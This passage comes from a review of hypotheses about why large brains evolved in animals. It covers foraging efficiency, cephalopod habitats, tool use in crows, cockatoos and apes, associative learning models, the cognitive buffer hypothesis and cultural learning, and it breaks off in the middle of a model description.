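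For a few months each year, the fruit eaters on this island depend mainly on one tree, *Dipteryx oleifera*. The team mapped almost every flowering *Dipteryx* from the air, using drones to spot its pink and purple crowns. They put collars on two kinds of monkey and on kinkajous and coatis, which are relatives of the raccoon with smaller brains. The collars recorded each animal's position every four minutes, as well as its movements, so the team could tell feeding from resting. After exclusions they had data on 42 animals, all of which faced the same problem of getting from one fruit tree to the next. For each day they calculated

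path efficiency = active time in *Dipteryx* trees ÷ distance travelled

The last row of this table divides the average active time by the average distance, which gives a rough idea of the result.

| | Capuchin | Spider monkey | Kinkajou | Coati |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQ | 4.16 | 2.93 | 1.87 | 1.16 |
| Brain mass | 70 g | 105 g | 33 g | 44 g |
| Distance per day | 3.5 km | 3.1 km | 2.9 km | 3.5 km |
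| Active time in fruit trees per day | 83 min | 119 min | 76 min | 138 min |
| Active minutes per km | 24 | 39 | 26 | 39 |

The monkeys were not significantly more efficient foragers than the kinkajous and coatis. Coatis, which had the lowest EQ, got about as much feeding time per kilometre as spider monkeys and more than capuchins. None of the animals wandered at random. They visited between 4 and 12 *Dipteryx* trees a day on average, while simulated animals moving at random came across less than one.

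Hirsch and colleagues doubt that fruit was plentiful enough to make good routes unnecessary, because efficiency was higher in the first hours of activity, when the animals were hungriest, and the monkeys had no advantage then either. They also note that navigation depends mainly on the hippocampus, which has not expanded in larger-brained primates. Most of the growth was in the neocortex and cerebellum. Chickadees, by contrast, have a larger hippocampus where winters are harsher.

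The result is strong evidence against the assumption that larger-brained fruit eaters choose better routes between trees. A large brain might still help with other foraging skills, such as timing visits to catch more ripe fruit or extracting food that other animals cannot reach, and capuchins are the only one of the four species known to use tools in the wild. The study also does not test whether fruit supplied the energy for brains that evolved for other reasons. Path efficiency is a crude measure, because a monkey may eat faster than a coati or digest more of each fruit, and climbing probably uses more energy than walking. The four species are two monkeys and two relatives of the raccoon, so the study is also close to a single comparison between two lineages.

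### Large brains in solitary animals

Most cephalopods are solitary and give their young little or no care, so stable groups cannot explain their large brains. Basava and colleagues searched 3,933 papers for information on the 79 species with usable measurements of adult brains. Their preregistered predictions came from a model in which animals that learn by trial and error evolve larger brains where knowing more helps them obtain more calories. Such animals benefit little from company, so the model predicts a weak, absent or negative relationship between brain size and sociality.

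The team compared brain volumes while controlling for body length, shared ancestry and how much each species had been studied. The estimates below are on a logarithmic scale, in standard deviations of brain size. Those for depth are per standard deviation of depth.

| Trait | Estimated effect on brain size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Living on or near the seafloor rather than in open water | +0.58 | 0.08 to 1.07 |
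| Greater minimum depth | −0.17 | −0.28 to −0.04 |
| Greater maximum depth | −0.10 | −0.26 to 0.04 |
| Gregarious rather than solitary | −0.26 | −0.60 to 0.17 |

Species that live on the seafloor or in shallower water had larger brains, as the model predicted. The effect of habitat was about two thirds as large as that of body length. Gregarious species did not have larger brains, even when the team looked only at squid and cuttlefish, so the large brains of solitary octopuses do not explain the result.

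The finding on sociality is not decisive. The interval includes a small positive effect. "Gregarious" here mostly means swimming in schools, which need not involve the lasting individual relationships that make group life difficult. Schooling also occurs in only one of the two main branches of the cephalopod tree, which limits the number of independent comparisons.

The habitat result does not distinguish the effect of difficult food from that of rich food. Shallow seafloors tend to have more kinds of prey and more calories than the deep sea or open water, so they could both favor clever foragers and supply the energy for a large brain. Basava and her colleagues make no causal claim. They note that larger brains may instead have allowed some species to move into complex habitats, or that habitat may be correlated with another trait that evolved alongside brain size. Their sample covers only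 about a tenth of living species, and for most of those, only one animal's brain was measured.

Predation may be one hidden factor. Cephalopods have soft bodies and many predators, and their elaborate camouflage and other defences suggest that avoiding fish shaped their behaviour, but records of what eats each species were too incomplete to test this firmly. The way octopuses feed may also matter, because much of their prey hides in shells or crevices and they have to extract it after finding it.

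## Tool use and the handling of objects in crows, parrots and primates

According to the technical intelligence hypothesis, natural selection favored intelligence because it helped animals extract food, handle objects and use tools. A spider monkey has done the hardest part of foraging once it reaches a tree with ripe fruit, but a chimpanzee that reaches a termite mound still has to get the termites out.

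Sue Parker and Kathleen Gibson proposed the extractive foraging hypothesis in the 1970s. As Colbourne and Auersperg (2025) summarise it in *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, some omnivorous primates needed energy-rich foods that were enclosed in something else. Opening these foods took dexterity, and the supply was seasonal or unreliable. An animal that eats one such food all year can evolve a special beak or a fixed routine for it, but one that eats many, each for a few weeks, gains more from a general skill with objects.

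Richard Byrne, who had helped to develop the social hypothesis, drew attention to skilled food processing without tools. *Manipulation complexity in primates coevolved with brain size and terrestriality* (Heldstab, Kosonen and colleagues, 2016) reports that Byrne and his colleagues recorded 72 functionally distinct hand actions in wild mountain gorillas. Wild gorillas rarely use tools. If selection favoured skilled hands and the brains to direct them, tool use may be just one result.

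### What a tool adds to foraging

An animal peeling a fruit has to manage one spatial relation, between its hand and the fruit. Cracking a nut with a stone adds two more, between the nut and the anvil and between the stone and the nut. Colbourne and Auersperg, drawing on work by Dorothy Fragaszy and others, argue that a task gets harder as it involves more of these relations, and as they have to be more exact or change while the animal acts. This would explain why parrots more often scratch themselves with an object than use one object on another.

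The actions also have to come in the right order. Lind and Jon-And (2025), in *Sequences and animal intelligence*, write out nut-cracking as five actions: take a nut, place it on an anvil, take a stone, strike, and eat. An animal that can do m different things and tries sequences of length l at random should need about

attempts = mˡ ÷ r

where r is the number of sequences that produce food. With ten behaviours and one successful sequence, a three-step solution takes about 1,000 attempts, a five-step one 100,000 and a ten-step one 10 billion. Young wild chimpanzees take nearly four years to put the nut-cracking actions together, even though they can watch adults do it.

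Tool users also have to notice problems. At Bossou in Guinea, for example, some chimpanzees steady an anvil by pushing a small stone under it. *Sequential Tool Use in Great Apes* also describes the difficulty an animal faces when it needs one tool to reach another and has to resist trying the first tool on the food.

### New Caledonian crows

New Caledonian crows live in forest, where they are hard to watch. For *Activity profiles and hook-tool use of New Caledonian crows*, Troscianko and Rutz (2015) fixed small video cameras to the tails of 19 wild crows and recovered 714 minutes of film from ten of them. One crow took 179 seconds to snap off a forked twig, strip its bark and leaves, and work the stump of the fork into a hook. Another made a hooked tool in 59 seconds and then probed with it for more than eleven minutes, picking it up again when it fell. Only four of the ten crows used tools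 on film, but tool-related behaviour made up 19% of all the foraging.

Part of this skill is inherited. Crows that grow up without seeing a tool user still develop basic stick use, and the species' unusually straight bill suits tool use. Wild crows sometimes bend the handles of their hooked tools, so Betty's wire hook is less surprising than it first seemed, although she used the bend as the hook itself.

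Von Bayern, Danel and colleagues (2018), in *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows*, gave the species a problem further from its natural habits. Eight wild-caught crows first learned to push food out of a box with a long stick. The experimenters then replaced the stick with pieces that were too short, some hollow and others thin enough to fit inside them. After handling the pieces for about four to six minutes, four crows joined two together without having been shown how, and used the longer stick to get the food. The other four kept poking at the food with single pieces.

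The successful crows also joined drinking straws to sticks or pipe cleaners. In another test, the food was sometimes close enough to reach with one piece. The crows began with a joined tool in 79% of trials when the food was far away and 29% when it was close, although the difference was statistically significant for only two of the four crows. When even two pieces joined together were too short, one of the three crows tested made tools from three and four pieces.

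About a century ago, Sultan, a chimpanzee studied by the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, joined two bamboo poles. He had handled them for over an hour, and someone had given him a hint by poking a finger into the hollow end of one.

### Goffin's cockatoos

Goffin's cockatoos, from Indonesia's Tanimbar islands, have no known inherited specialisation for tool use, and their curved beaks make it awkward to hold a stick. *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?* reports no tool use in more than 1,800 recordings of wild birds. Later, two wild birds in a temporary aviary made up to three kinds of wooden tool to get at the seeds of the sea mango fruit. They used a thick one as a wedge, a slim one for cutting and a long, broad one as a spoon. *Wild Goffin's cockatoos flexibly manufacture and use tool sets* also reports signs that free birds make and use tools, but the habit is not species-wide.

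A bird that uses several tools in turn might be solving several separate problems. To test this, Osuna-Mascaró, O’Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible tool set transport in Goffin’s cockatoos*, put a cashew behind a membrane. The bird needed a short, rigid stick to tear the membrane and a long, flexible straw to knock out the nut. Seven of ten captive cockatoos got the nut at least once, two of them in about half a minute on their first attempt.

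Five birds then faced a random mixture of boxes with and without a membrane, and had to climb or fly to the box carrying whatever tools they chose. Four carried both tools at least once, and three did so repeatedly. The table shows how often those three carried both.

| Bird | Box that required both tools | Box that required only the long tool |
|---|---|---|
| Pipin | 22 of 22 trials | 11 of 23 |
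| Kiwi | 17 of 23 | 5 of 22 |
| Figaro | 11 of 13 | 7 of 10 |

Only one bird, Kiwi, regularly left the unnecessary tool behind. But carrying an extra tool takes little effort, and a bird that brings only one to a box with a membrane has to make a second trip. The birds carried both tools by sliding one inside the other, which the tools' shape made easy.

### Chimpanzees and other apes

The cockatoo experiment copies a problem that wild chimpanzees solve in the Goualougo Triangle, a forest in the Republic of Congo. The chimpanzees punch a hole in a termite mound with a stout stick and then fish for termites with a thin, flexible one. Byrne suggested in 2004 that they might treat a blocked mound and an open one as unrelated problems. He later withdrew this objection in work with Crickette Sanz and David Morgan, who had seen chimpanzees bring both tools or only the fishing probe, depending on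 the state of the mound.

*What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) describes a controlled experiment from 2006 in which Mulcahy and Call tested whether bonobos and orangutans would save a tool for later. The apes first learned to get a reward with a tube or a hook. Then, while the reward was out of reach, they chose between the useful tool and three useless objects. They left the room after choosing and came back 1 or 14 hours later. Over runs of 12 or 16 trials, they chose the useful tool more often than the 25% expected by chance.

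Crows, cockatoos and apes can all solve problems that involve several objects and steps, using very different body parts. Every New Caledonian crow seems to inherit some basis for using sticks as tools, while cockatoos and apes depend more on individual discovery and learning. Chimpanzees have a much wider repertoire, with 42 known forms of tool use in the wild. In the experiments on birds, individuals of the same species varied greatly, so a success shows only what some members of the species can do.

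### Hands, brains and innovation across species

If handling food selected for intelligence, species that do it in more complex ways should have larger brains. Heldstab's team watched 36 primate species feeding in zoos and recorded 962 bouts of food handling. They sorted the actions into eight categories, according to whether the animal used one or both hands, moved its fingers separately, and handled one object or two. They then tested whether the categories could be ranked so that a species capable of one could also do all those below it. This pattern held exactly for 86% of species.

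Species with higher average scores for object handling had larger relative brain sizes and did better on cognitive tests. Diet quality did not affect the link with brain size, which makes it less likely that rich food explains the result. Species that use tools in the wild also scored higher, though partly because the scale ranks handling two objects at once highest. The analysis cannot show whether complex handling led to larger brains or larger brains made it possible. An earlier study of carnivores found no link between brain size and skill with the forelimbs.

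Primate brain size may have more to do with manual dexterity than with tool use. *Human dexterity and brains evolved hand in hand* (Baker, Barton and Venditti, 2025) compared 95 living and extinct primate species and found that those with longer thumbs relative to their fingers had larger brains. The 28 living species observed using tools followed the same pattern as the rest. This fits Byrne's emphasis on food processing better than the idea that tools drove brain growth. The result doesn't show whether the extra brain tissue supports reasoning or mainly controls fine movements.

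Another kind of test counts published reports of animals doing something new, such as eating an unfamiliar food or opening a container. Colbourne and Auersperg cite Overington and colleagues (2009) as part of the evidence that more innovative birds have larger brains, especially when the innovations are technical, which includes tool use. For primates, they cite Navarrete and colleagues (2016) for a strong relationship between brain size and new forms of tool use. Lefebvre (2013), in *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, reviews similar links with the size of particular forebrain regions in both groups.

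Such counts depend heavily on how closely people watch each species. Researchers usually correct for this by using the number of papers on a species as a measure of effort and fitting

log(innovation reports) = a + b × log(papers) + remainder

The corrected score is a species' number of reported innovations minus the number typical for species with as many papers. Suppose species with 100 papers typically have two reported innovations, and species with 1,000 papers typically have ten. A bird species with 100 papers and six reports then scores well above average, while one with 1,000 papers and eight reports scores below average, despite its higher raw count.

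The correction cannot remove every bias. Observers who expect crows to be clever may be more likely to notice and publish a clever act by a crow than one by a pigeon. Papers also miss behaviour that people see at home. Amalia Bastos and her colleagues raised the number of parrot species known to use tools from 11 to 28 by searching YouTube, as Science News reports in *What parrots can teach us about human intelligence*.

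Even a perfect count of tool use would not separate selection for technical skill from other pressures. Reader, Hager and Laland found that rates of tool use, extractive foraging, innovation, social learning and tactical deception tend to rise together across primate species. A correlation between tool use and brain size could therefore reflect selection on any of these, including tactical deception, which is central to one social hypothesis.

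### Tool users that do not fit

Some species use tools readily in captivity but rarely or never in the wild. Nobody has recorded wild rooks using tools, yet captive rooks make and use them. In a survey of a dozen zoos, nearly all the gorillas used tools. Captive bonobos use as wide a range of tools as chimpanzees do, but wild bonobos hardly ever use them to feed. Direct experiments find few differences between the great apes.

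These cases count against the narrow claim that using tools selected for the ability to use them. They are less of a problem for the extractive and food-processing versions of the claim, because animals can evolve skilled handling of objects without using tools. Great apes may also have inherited the ability from a common ancestor that used it more. A third possibility is that captive animals with sticks and free time are using a general problem-solving ability that evolved for other reasons.

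Bruce, a captive kea with no upper beak, is an example of such a transfer. He cleans his feathers with a pebble held between his tongue and lower beak, and no other kea in his group does this. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that he cleaned his feathers with about 94% of the pebbles he picked up. When he dropped one, he almost always retrieved it or found a similar one.

Some small-brained animals use tools, even often, so tool use evidently neither requires a large brain nor reliably produces one. Digger wasps pound soil over their burrows with a stone. In the dry season, woodpecker finches on one Galápagos island catch half their prey with twigs or spines. Some wrasses, a family of fish, also use objects, but comparisons of fish have found no direct link between object use and brain size.

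The division between rigid small-brained tool users and flexible large-brained ones also has exceptions. Woodpecker finches develop tool use without another bird to copy, but five young ones in an experiment invented a levering movement that would not work in their natural habitat. Colbourne and Auersperg therefore propose that tool users share a motivation to combine objects, even without a reward, and that cognition affects how varied and skilled the resulting tool use is.

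The best support for this comes from experiments in which nine parrot and three corvid species played with rings, sticks and blocks. Only Goffin's cockatoos and young New Caledonian crows combined three loose objects. The crows mostly put objects into holes, as they do when foraging, while the cockatoos also stacked rings on poles. The cockatoos played this way before anyone had seen their group use tools. Evidence from a few species is not enough to establish the cause, but the proposal explains why many dexterous animals never become tool users.

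### Chains of associations

A long sequence of actions looks planned, but Lind and Jon-And argue that an animal can build one without representing the whole. The animal only has to learn which action to take in each situation, and which situations are good to be in. In the model they favour, an animal that takes action B in situation S and ends up in situation S′ learns as follows:

change in v = α × (u′ + w′ − v)

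change in w = α × (u′ + w′ − w)

Here v is the learned value of taking action B in situation S, and w is the learned value of S. The terms u′ and w′ are the inborn and learned values of S′, and α sets how fast the animal learns. The animal usually chooses the action with the highest v, but sometimes tries another.

Suppose a nut kernel has an inborn value of 6, α is 0.2, and nothing else has any value yet. A chimpanzee that happens to open a nut and eats it then gives an open nut a value of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The next time it strikes a nut open, holding a stone over a nut gains a value of 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. With repetition, the value spreads back to picking up the stone and finally to finding the nut, and each step leads to a situation that prompts the next one.

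Lind used this model to simulate the ape experiment and the experiment in which ravens saved tools and tokens. The simulated animals chose the right object well above chance and reproduced the ravens' higher success rate. The ravens had more training beforehand, including 35 rewarded exchanges of a token. The model failed without w because picking up a tool never brought an immediate reward. The full model underestimated how well the ravens did with tools. Its good fit does not prove that animals learn this way, but it means that neither experiment is strong evidence that the animals imagined the future.

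Chaining can also produce solutions that look like sudden insight. *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* describes a replica of another of Köhler's experiments, in which Robert Epstein and his colleagues trained pigeons in separate sessions to push a box and to climb on a box to peck an image of a banana. Some of the pigeons then combined the two actions.

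Compound tools are harder to explain this way, because the crows had never been rewarded for joining pieces before their first success. Crows naturally poke sticks into holes, so two pieces might have stuck together by accident. But von Bayern and colleagues observed that the crows pushed the pieces together steadily and hard, unlike their usual rapid probing, and took the finished tool to the box. Their later successes are weaker evidence, because by then joining pieces had brought them food.

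Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, tested whether crows plan or just prefer objects linked to past rewards. Crows learned to use a stick, a stone and a hook, each with a different device. In the test they saw either the stone device or the hook device. Five minutes later, in another compartment, they chose one item from the three tools, a ball and a piece of apple. Ten minutes after that, they could go to the device. The stick had brought them the most food in recent training, so a crow choosing by past reward should have picked it. Three of the four crows chose the correct tool in 9, 7 and 7 of 10 trials, compared with 2 expected by chance.

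This is evidence against each tool having a fixed learned value. It does not rule out association altogether, because a crow could have learned to connect each device with its tool and then remembered which device it had seen. Boeckle's team consider this unlikely but possible.

The cockatoos' choices are easier to explain by association. The box was in view when they chose their tools, and they received rewards throughout, so the sight of a membrane could have become a cue to pick up both. But when the birds carried both tools, they took the second without waiting for the result of using the first.

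The chaining account also fits evidence that animals remember the order of events poorly. In *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis*, Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) discuss a test by Reindl and colleagues in which animals had to respond to one particular order of two items. None of the 47 monkeys passed the training, and only one of 13 chimpanzees learned the task, after 324 trials. Reindl and colleagues think that earlier experiments underestimated animals by using arbitrary sequences, while Lind's team see the slow learning as support for their own view. A chimpanzee can still crack nuts even if its memory for order is weak, because the nut, stone and anvil stay in front of it and it can see what remains to be done.

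Learning by association can also achieve more than people often assume. Lind points out that his model resembles reinforcement learning, which trains a system to favor actions that earned more reward. Programs trained this way have beaten human masters at chess and Go, but they also searched ahead through possible moves, which Lind's model cannot do.

If chaining explains most animal tool use, technical pressures may still have shaped these lineages by favouring curiosity, persistence and faster learning more than the ability to picture a solution in advance. The first joined tools in the crow experiment, made by only four birds, are the hardest result here to explain by chaining.

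## Changing environments and the cognitive buffer hypothesis

An animal uses up time and food when it tries things out. Where conditions never change, it would do better to inherit the right habits than to experiment, so curiosity and fast learning should be most useful where inherited habits often fail. According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, large brains evolved because flexible behaviour protects animals when conditions change. The neuroscientist John Allman and his colleagues published an early version of the hypothesis in 1993.

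According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, large brains help animals survive changing conditions, such as a food supply that fails in some winters, by making their behaviour more flexible. A flexible animal can switch to another food or find a new way to get food when an animal with fixed habits would starve. A large brain takes a long time to grow, which delays breeding, but an animal that survives better has more years to breed. If those extra years more than make up for the late start, animals with larger brains leave more offspring, and large brains spread.

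The hypothesis can fail in several ways. A change may come too fast for learning to help, or the extra years of life may be too few to make up for the delay. Even if large-brained animals survive change better, their large brains may have evolved for another reason, before conditions began to vary.

### When learning beats inherited behaviour

Learning is one kind of flexible behaviour, and theorists have worked out in some detail when selection favours it. The behavioural ecologist David Stephens argued in 1991 that the timing of environmental change matters. Dridi and Lehmann (2015), in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, describe what became the consensus, that the environment must differ between generations but stay predictable within a lifetime. When offspring face the same conditions as their parents, selection can build the right response into them from birth.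 Learning is also no help if conditions change at random from day to day, because what an animal learned yesterday no longer applies.

Suppose a bird eats 100 berries in its life. Some are red and some are blue, and at any moment each berry of one colour provides 1 unit of food while the other colour provides none. One kind of bird inherits a taste for red. Another kind, the learner, has no inborn preference. It picks its first ten berries at random and then keeps to the colour that fed it. Its larger brain uses 5 units of food over its life. If the good colour never changes during that life, the learner gets about 5 units from the first ten berries and 90 from the rest, which leaves about 90 after subtracting what its larger brain uses.

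| Environment | Inherited taste for red | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Constant: red is always good | 100 | 90 |
| Changing between lives: chance picks the good colour once per generation | 50 on average | 90 |
| Random within a life: chance picks the good colour anew for every berry | 50 on average | 45 |

The learner wins only when the good colour changes between lives but not within them. The change does not have to be frequent, because if red is good in a share q of generations, the inherited taste earns 100q on average, and learning wins whenever q is below 0.9. This average also overstates the value of the inherited taste, since a population in which every bird eats only red would starve in the first generation when only blue was good.

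This reasoning has some experimental support. *Origins of Knowledge* describes work in which Aimee Dunlap and Stephens paired a bad taste with a colour or a smell over dozens of generations of fruit flies. The past reliability of each pairing affected what the flies evolved to learn.

Dridi and Lehmann agree that conditions must be predictable within a life, but not that they must differ between generations. In their model, an animal can store a limited number of responses, and evolution determines how many are inborn and how many the animal can learn. Inborn responses are always correct, but the animal forgets a learned one unless it meets the same situation again soon enough. Every generation faces the same set of situations, but an animal deals with only some of them at a time.

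Suppose there are 1,000 possible situations, five of which occur during any one period, and the animal can store ten responses. If all ten are inborn, they cover 1% of what it meets. If it learns instead, and the five situations rarely change, the chance that it has met the present situation within its last ten encounters is about

1 − (4/5)¹⁰ = 0.89

In the model, more situations generally favoured more learning. A tropical forest with a steady climate but hundreds of kinds of food might therefore select for learning, even if nothing changed from one generation to the next.

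Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) point out in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* that models of learning also differ in how they define change. This affects how to interpret the tests on birds, which mostly measure how much temperature and rainfall vary within a year and how regular the pattern is from year to year. A hard winter is a large change, but if it comes every year, a bird can inherit the right response, such as flying south.

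### Brain size and survival

Sol, Székely and colleagues (2007), in *Big-brained birds survive better in nature*, were the first to test whether adults of large-brained species have lower death rates. They collected annual death rates from published studies of 303 wild bird populations, covering 224 species from the tropics to the polar regions. Species with larger brains relative to their body size had lower adult mortality. The analysis accounted for similarities among related species and among populations from the same region, but the team had to estimate brain size for 40 species from other members of the same genus.

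Larger-brained birds also tend to live longer. Minias and Podlaszczuk (2017), in *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds*, found this in a sample of 384 species, and *Coevolution of relative brain size and life expectancy in parrots* reports a similar link in parrots. The pattern does not hold in every lineage. Basava and colleagues cite an analysis of whales and dolphins in which species with larger brains had shorter lives. Many cephalopods have large brains and die after breeding once, so a long breeding life cannot offset the demands of their brains.

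Even in primates, a longer adult life may not be enough. A population keeps its numbers only if each newborn female leaves, on average, at least one newborn daughter. Roughly,

daughters per female = share surviving to breed × breeding years × daughters per year

Suppose half of all females survive to breed, and each survivor has 0.2 daughters a year for ten years. Each female born then has an average of 0.5 × 10 × 0.2 = 1 daughter. If a larger brain adds one breeding year but lowers the birth rate to 0.16 daughters a year, the average falls to 0.88 and the population shrinks. But if the share surviving to breed also rises to 60%, the average is about 1.06.

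Song and van Schaik (2025), in *Slowly but Surely*, think that real primates face this problem. On average, primate species whose relative brain size is one standard deviation larger first breed 0.6 standard deviations later and have a birth rate 0.5 lower, but their maximum lifespan is only 0.2 longer. They therefore used long-term records of 18 wild species to study the survival of the young. Females were more likely to reach breeding age in species with larger relative brain sizes, and the difference was already visible in the first year. The estimated effect of relative brain size was 0.77 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 for body mass.

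A primate in its first year depends on its mother, so its own flexibility can hardly explain its survival. Song and van Schaik suggest that larger-brained parents protect and feed their young better. This would strengthen the weakest step in the argument, but the benefit would then come from good parenting, which is useful in constant conditions too. They also consider the alternative that selection favours mothers that breed slowly and stay alive while their young depend on them. Infant survival would then rise whether or not brains grew.

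Parental care may matter for a different reason, because growing brains need a lot of energy. *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates* argues this for vertebrates in general. If it is right, large brains evolved in lineages whose parents could supply that energy, and variable conditions may not have been necessary.

### Whether large brains or variable habitats came first

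The mortality study did not establish why large-brained birds survive better. They might cope better with change, or avoid predators better in any conditions. *Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds* (Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero, 2017) tested this with the North American Breeding Bird Survey, in which volunteers travel fixed routes every year and count the birds they see and hear. For 126 land species, it estimated how much each species' numbers varied from year to year around the long-term trend, and gave species with less variation a higher stability score.

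If a large brain helps in any climate, large-brained species should have steadier populations everywhere. If it helps against change in particular, the advantage should grow as the climate becomes more variable. The team's final equation put the effect of relative brain size on stability at

−0.01 + 0.08 × climate variability

On this scale, 0 means the mildest and most predictable conditions, where brain size made no detectable difference. At a variability of 4, towards the cold and unpredictable end of the range, the effect of brain size was 0.31. Small-brained species had wider population swings in more variable climates, while large-brained species stayed fairly steady. Migratory species, which avoid the worst of the year by leaving, also stayed fairly steady.

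This is good but indirect evidence that large brains protect birds against variable conditions, because the team measured swings in population size rather than deaths, and brain size rather than behaviour. The full model, which also included migration and lifespan, explained only 22% of the variation in stability.

The team then examined whether large brains evolved before or after lineages moved into variable climates, using 1,288 non-migratory bird species from around the world. They classed each species as having a large or a moderate brain for its body size, and as living in a stable or a variable climate. They then used the birds' family tree to estimate how often lineages had switched between these categories. If variable climates enlarged brains, lineages in those climates should have evolved large brains more often than lineages elsewhere. The team did not find this with any of the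 cut-offs they used to define "large" and "variable", and with some cut-offs large brains were more likely to evolve in stable climates. But with most cut-offs, lineages that already had large brains were more likely to move into variable climates than those with moderate brains.

Parrots, bowerbirds and hornbills all evolved large brains without any apparent history of harsh or variable climates. Corvids now live in such climates, but it is unclear whether they did so before they evolved large brains. Introduced animals provide more direct evidence that large brains help with colonisation, because their brains evolved before they arrived. When people release vertebrates outside their native range, larger-brained species establish themselves more often.

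This order of events weakens the cognitive buffer hypothesis but doesn't refute all of it. Large brains do seem to help birds cope with change, but that benefit need not be why they evolved. The order also explains why large-brained birds are common in variable places today, as Osvath and colleagues suspected for ravens. *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* had found that correlation and treated it as consistent with the hypothesis, but its method could not determine whether the large brains or the variable environments came first.

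The result is not final, because it relies on ancient brains and habitats inferred from living species and on climate data that begin in 1900. Some evidence also supports the original order. Birds that colonise oceanic islands seem to evolve larger brains than their mainland relatives, perhaps partly because food on islands is uncertain and the birds cannot easily leave.

Defenders of the hypothesis could also define variability more broadly. In *Which came first*, from Washington University in St. Louis, Botero observes that many parrots in steady tropical climates eat seeds and fruits containing toxins. They have to vary their diet to stay healthy, so they need to know where and when each food is available. The broader definition would cover these parrots, but it would make the cognitive buffer hypothesis hard to distinguish from the ecological intelligence hypothesis. Fristoe and colleagues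 warn that such a broad definition could lump together selection for problem solving, long-term memory and spatial awareness.

Timing is a problem in the human case too. The anthropologist Richard Potts proposed that increasingly large swings in climate favoured human ancestors who could adapt to many conditions over those suited to one habitat. Drilling at Olorgesailie in Kenya linked a sharp rise in variability 400,000 to 320,000 years ago to a major change in stone tools. *Through Time and Across Traits*, a 2026 assessment of explanations for human evolution, accepts the climate record but notes that this correlation comes from one well-dated site. The periods of high variability that Potts identified also ended before several changes in human behaviour, including the beginning of farming.

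### Small brains in variable climates

Ptarmigan live through the winter in northern Alaska, yet they and other grouse have some of the smallest brains for their body size of any birds. Fristoe and Botero (2019), in *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, tested whether such birds are exceptions. They grouped 1,280 non-migratory species by climate and compared each group with 10,000 random samples of the same size from the worldwide list. In most of the world, relative brain sizes followed a bell curve. In the coldest and least predictable regions, both large and small brains were more common than in the random samples, and medium ones were almost absent.

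The large-brained residents include ravens and Canada jays. They need rich food, which some store in autumn as chickadees do, and they raise few young. The small-brained residents include grouse, which eat buds, twigs and conifer needles. These foods are easy to find even in deep snow, but digesting them takes a large gut. Gut tissue, like brain tissue, uses a lot of energy, so a bird can hardly sustain large amounts of both. The small-brained residents also have large bodies, which lose heat more slowly and store more fat, and they produce many offspring, so their numbers recover quickly after a bad winter.

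A variable climate can select against a large brain, because the brain still needs energy when food is short. Brains might also adapt without growing. *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025) raises the possibility that a better-organised brain could do the same work using less energy, an improvement that studies of brain size alone would miss.

The split in brain sizes appeared only among birds that stay all year. The 623 migratory species in the study had a normal spread, which suggests that winter excludes medium-brained residents. Fristoe says in *Big brains or big guts* (Washington University in St. Louis) that birds following neither strategy have to leave for the winter. The data do not show how the two groups of residents arose. Grouse may have evolved smaller brains in response to northern winters, as Botero suggests, or their already small brains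 may have allowed them to settle there.

In animals with short lives, experiments can control the order of events. *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation* describes fruit flies that evolved under fluctuating temperatures. Flies in predictable conditions became better at surviving heat, while those in unpredictable conditions changed how they reproduced. The experiment did not test learning or brain size, but it shows that animals can adapt to unpredictable conditions through reproduction, as grouse seem to do by raising large broods.

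## Learning from others as a selection pressure

An animal that learns by trial and error suffers the consequences of its own mistakes, and what it has learned is usually lost when it dies. It can avoid many of those mistakes by learning from others, and can pick up in months what took them years to work out. Social learning depends on observing or interacting with others, or with what they leave behind, such as the stones at a nut-cracking site. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, learning skills from others selected for larger brains and better learning.

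Andrew Whiten, who had earlier stressed deceit among groupmates, proposed this hypothesis in 2007 with the primatologist Carel van Schaik. In *The evolution of animal 'cultures' and social intelligence*, they observe that many vertebrates and invertebrates learn socially, but few have lasting traditions and fewer still have culture, which they define as having several such traditions. Van Schaik recounts in *Scientific American* that he came to the idea by watching wild orangutans in Sumatran swamps. Orangutans are clever but spend much of their time alone, so rivalry within a group does not explain their intelligence well. He argues that intelligent animals are mostly the ones that learn solutions from one another.

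The social intelligence hypothesis treats other animals mainly as rivals and partners whose behaviour is hard to predict, while the cultural version treats them mainly as sources of skill. A young chimpanzee benefits from its mother's knowledge of how to crack nuts, even if her behaviour is easy to predict. One tolerant, skilled companion may therefore be more useful than fifty unskilled ones. Because these skills can involve food or tools, the cultural version might explain why so much of the shared cognitive profile is not social.

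In both hypotheses, intelligence can drive its own growth, and *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* treats them as the two main candidate explanations for the human brain's runaway growth. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) describes the cultural loop, in which good learners turn more inventions into lasting traditions, so their descendants have more to learn and benefit more from learning well.

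Van Schaik, Graber and colleagues reviewed field studies and found that young birds and mammals almost everywhere rely on social information to acquire skills, so opportunities to learn from others are common. But for the hypothesis to hold, selection for learning from others must also improve how well animals learn alone. Otherwise it would explain skill at copying but not the ability to solve new problems.

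### A model of brains and knowledge

*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) presents a mathematical model of a broader claim, that brains evolved to acquire, store and manage useful information from any source. Each simulated animal has a brain of size b and an amount of useful knowledge a, which cannot exceed b. The knowledge can be anything that helps the animal survive or breed, such as how to find water or outwit a rival.

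A newborn inherits its brain size from its single parent, with occasional mutations. It also inherits a probability of learning from others instead of alone. On average, it then acquires

knowledge from learning alone = ζ × b

knowledge from copying = τ × (knowledge of the animal it copies)

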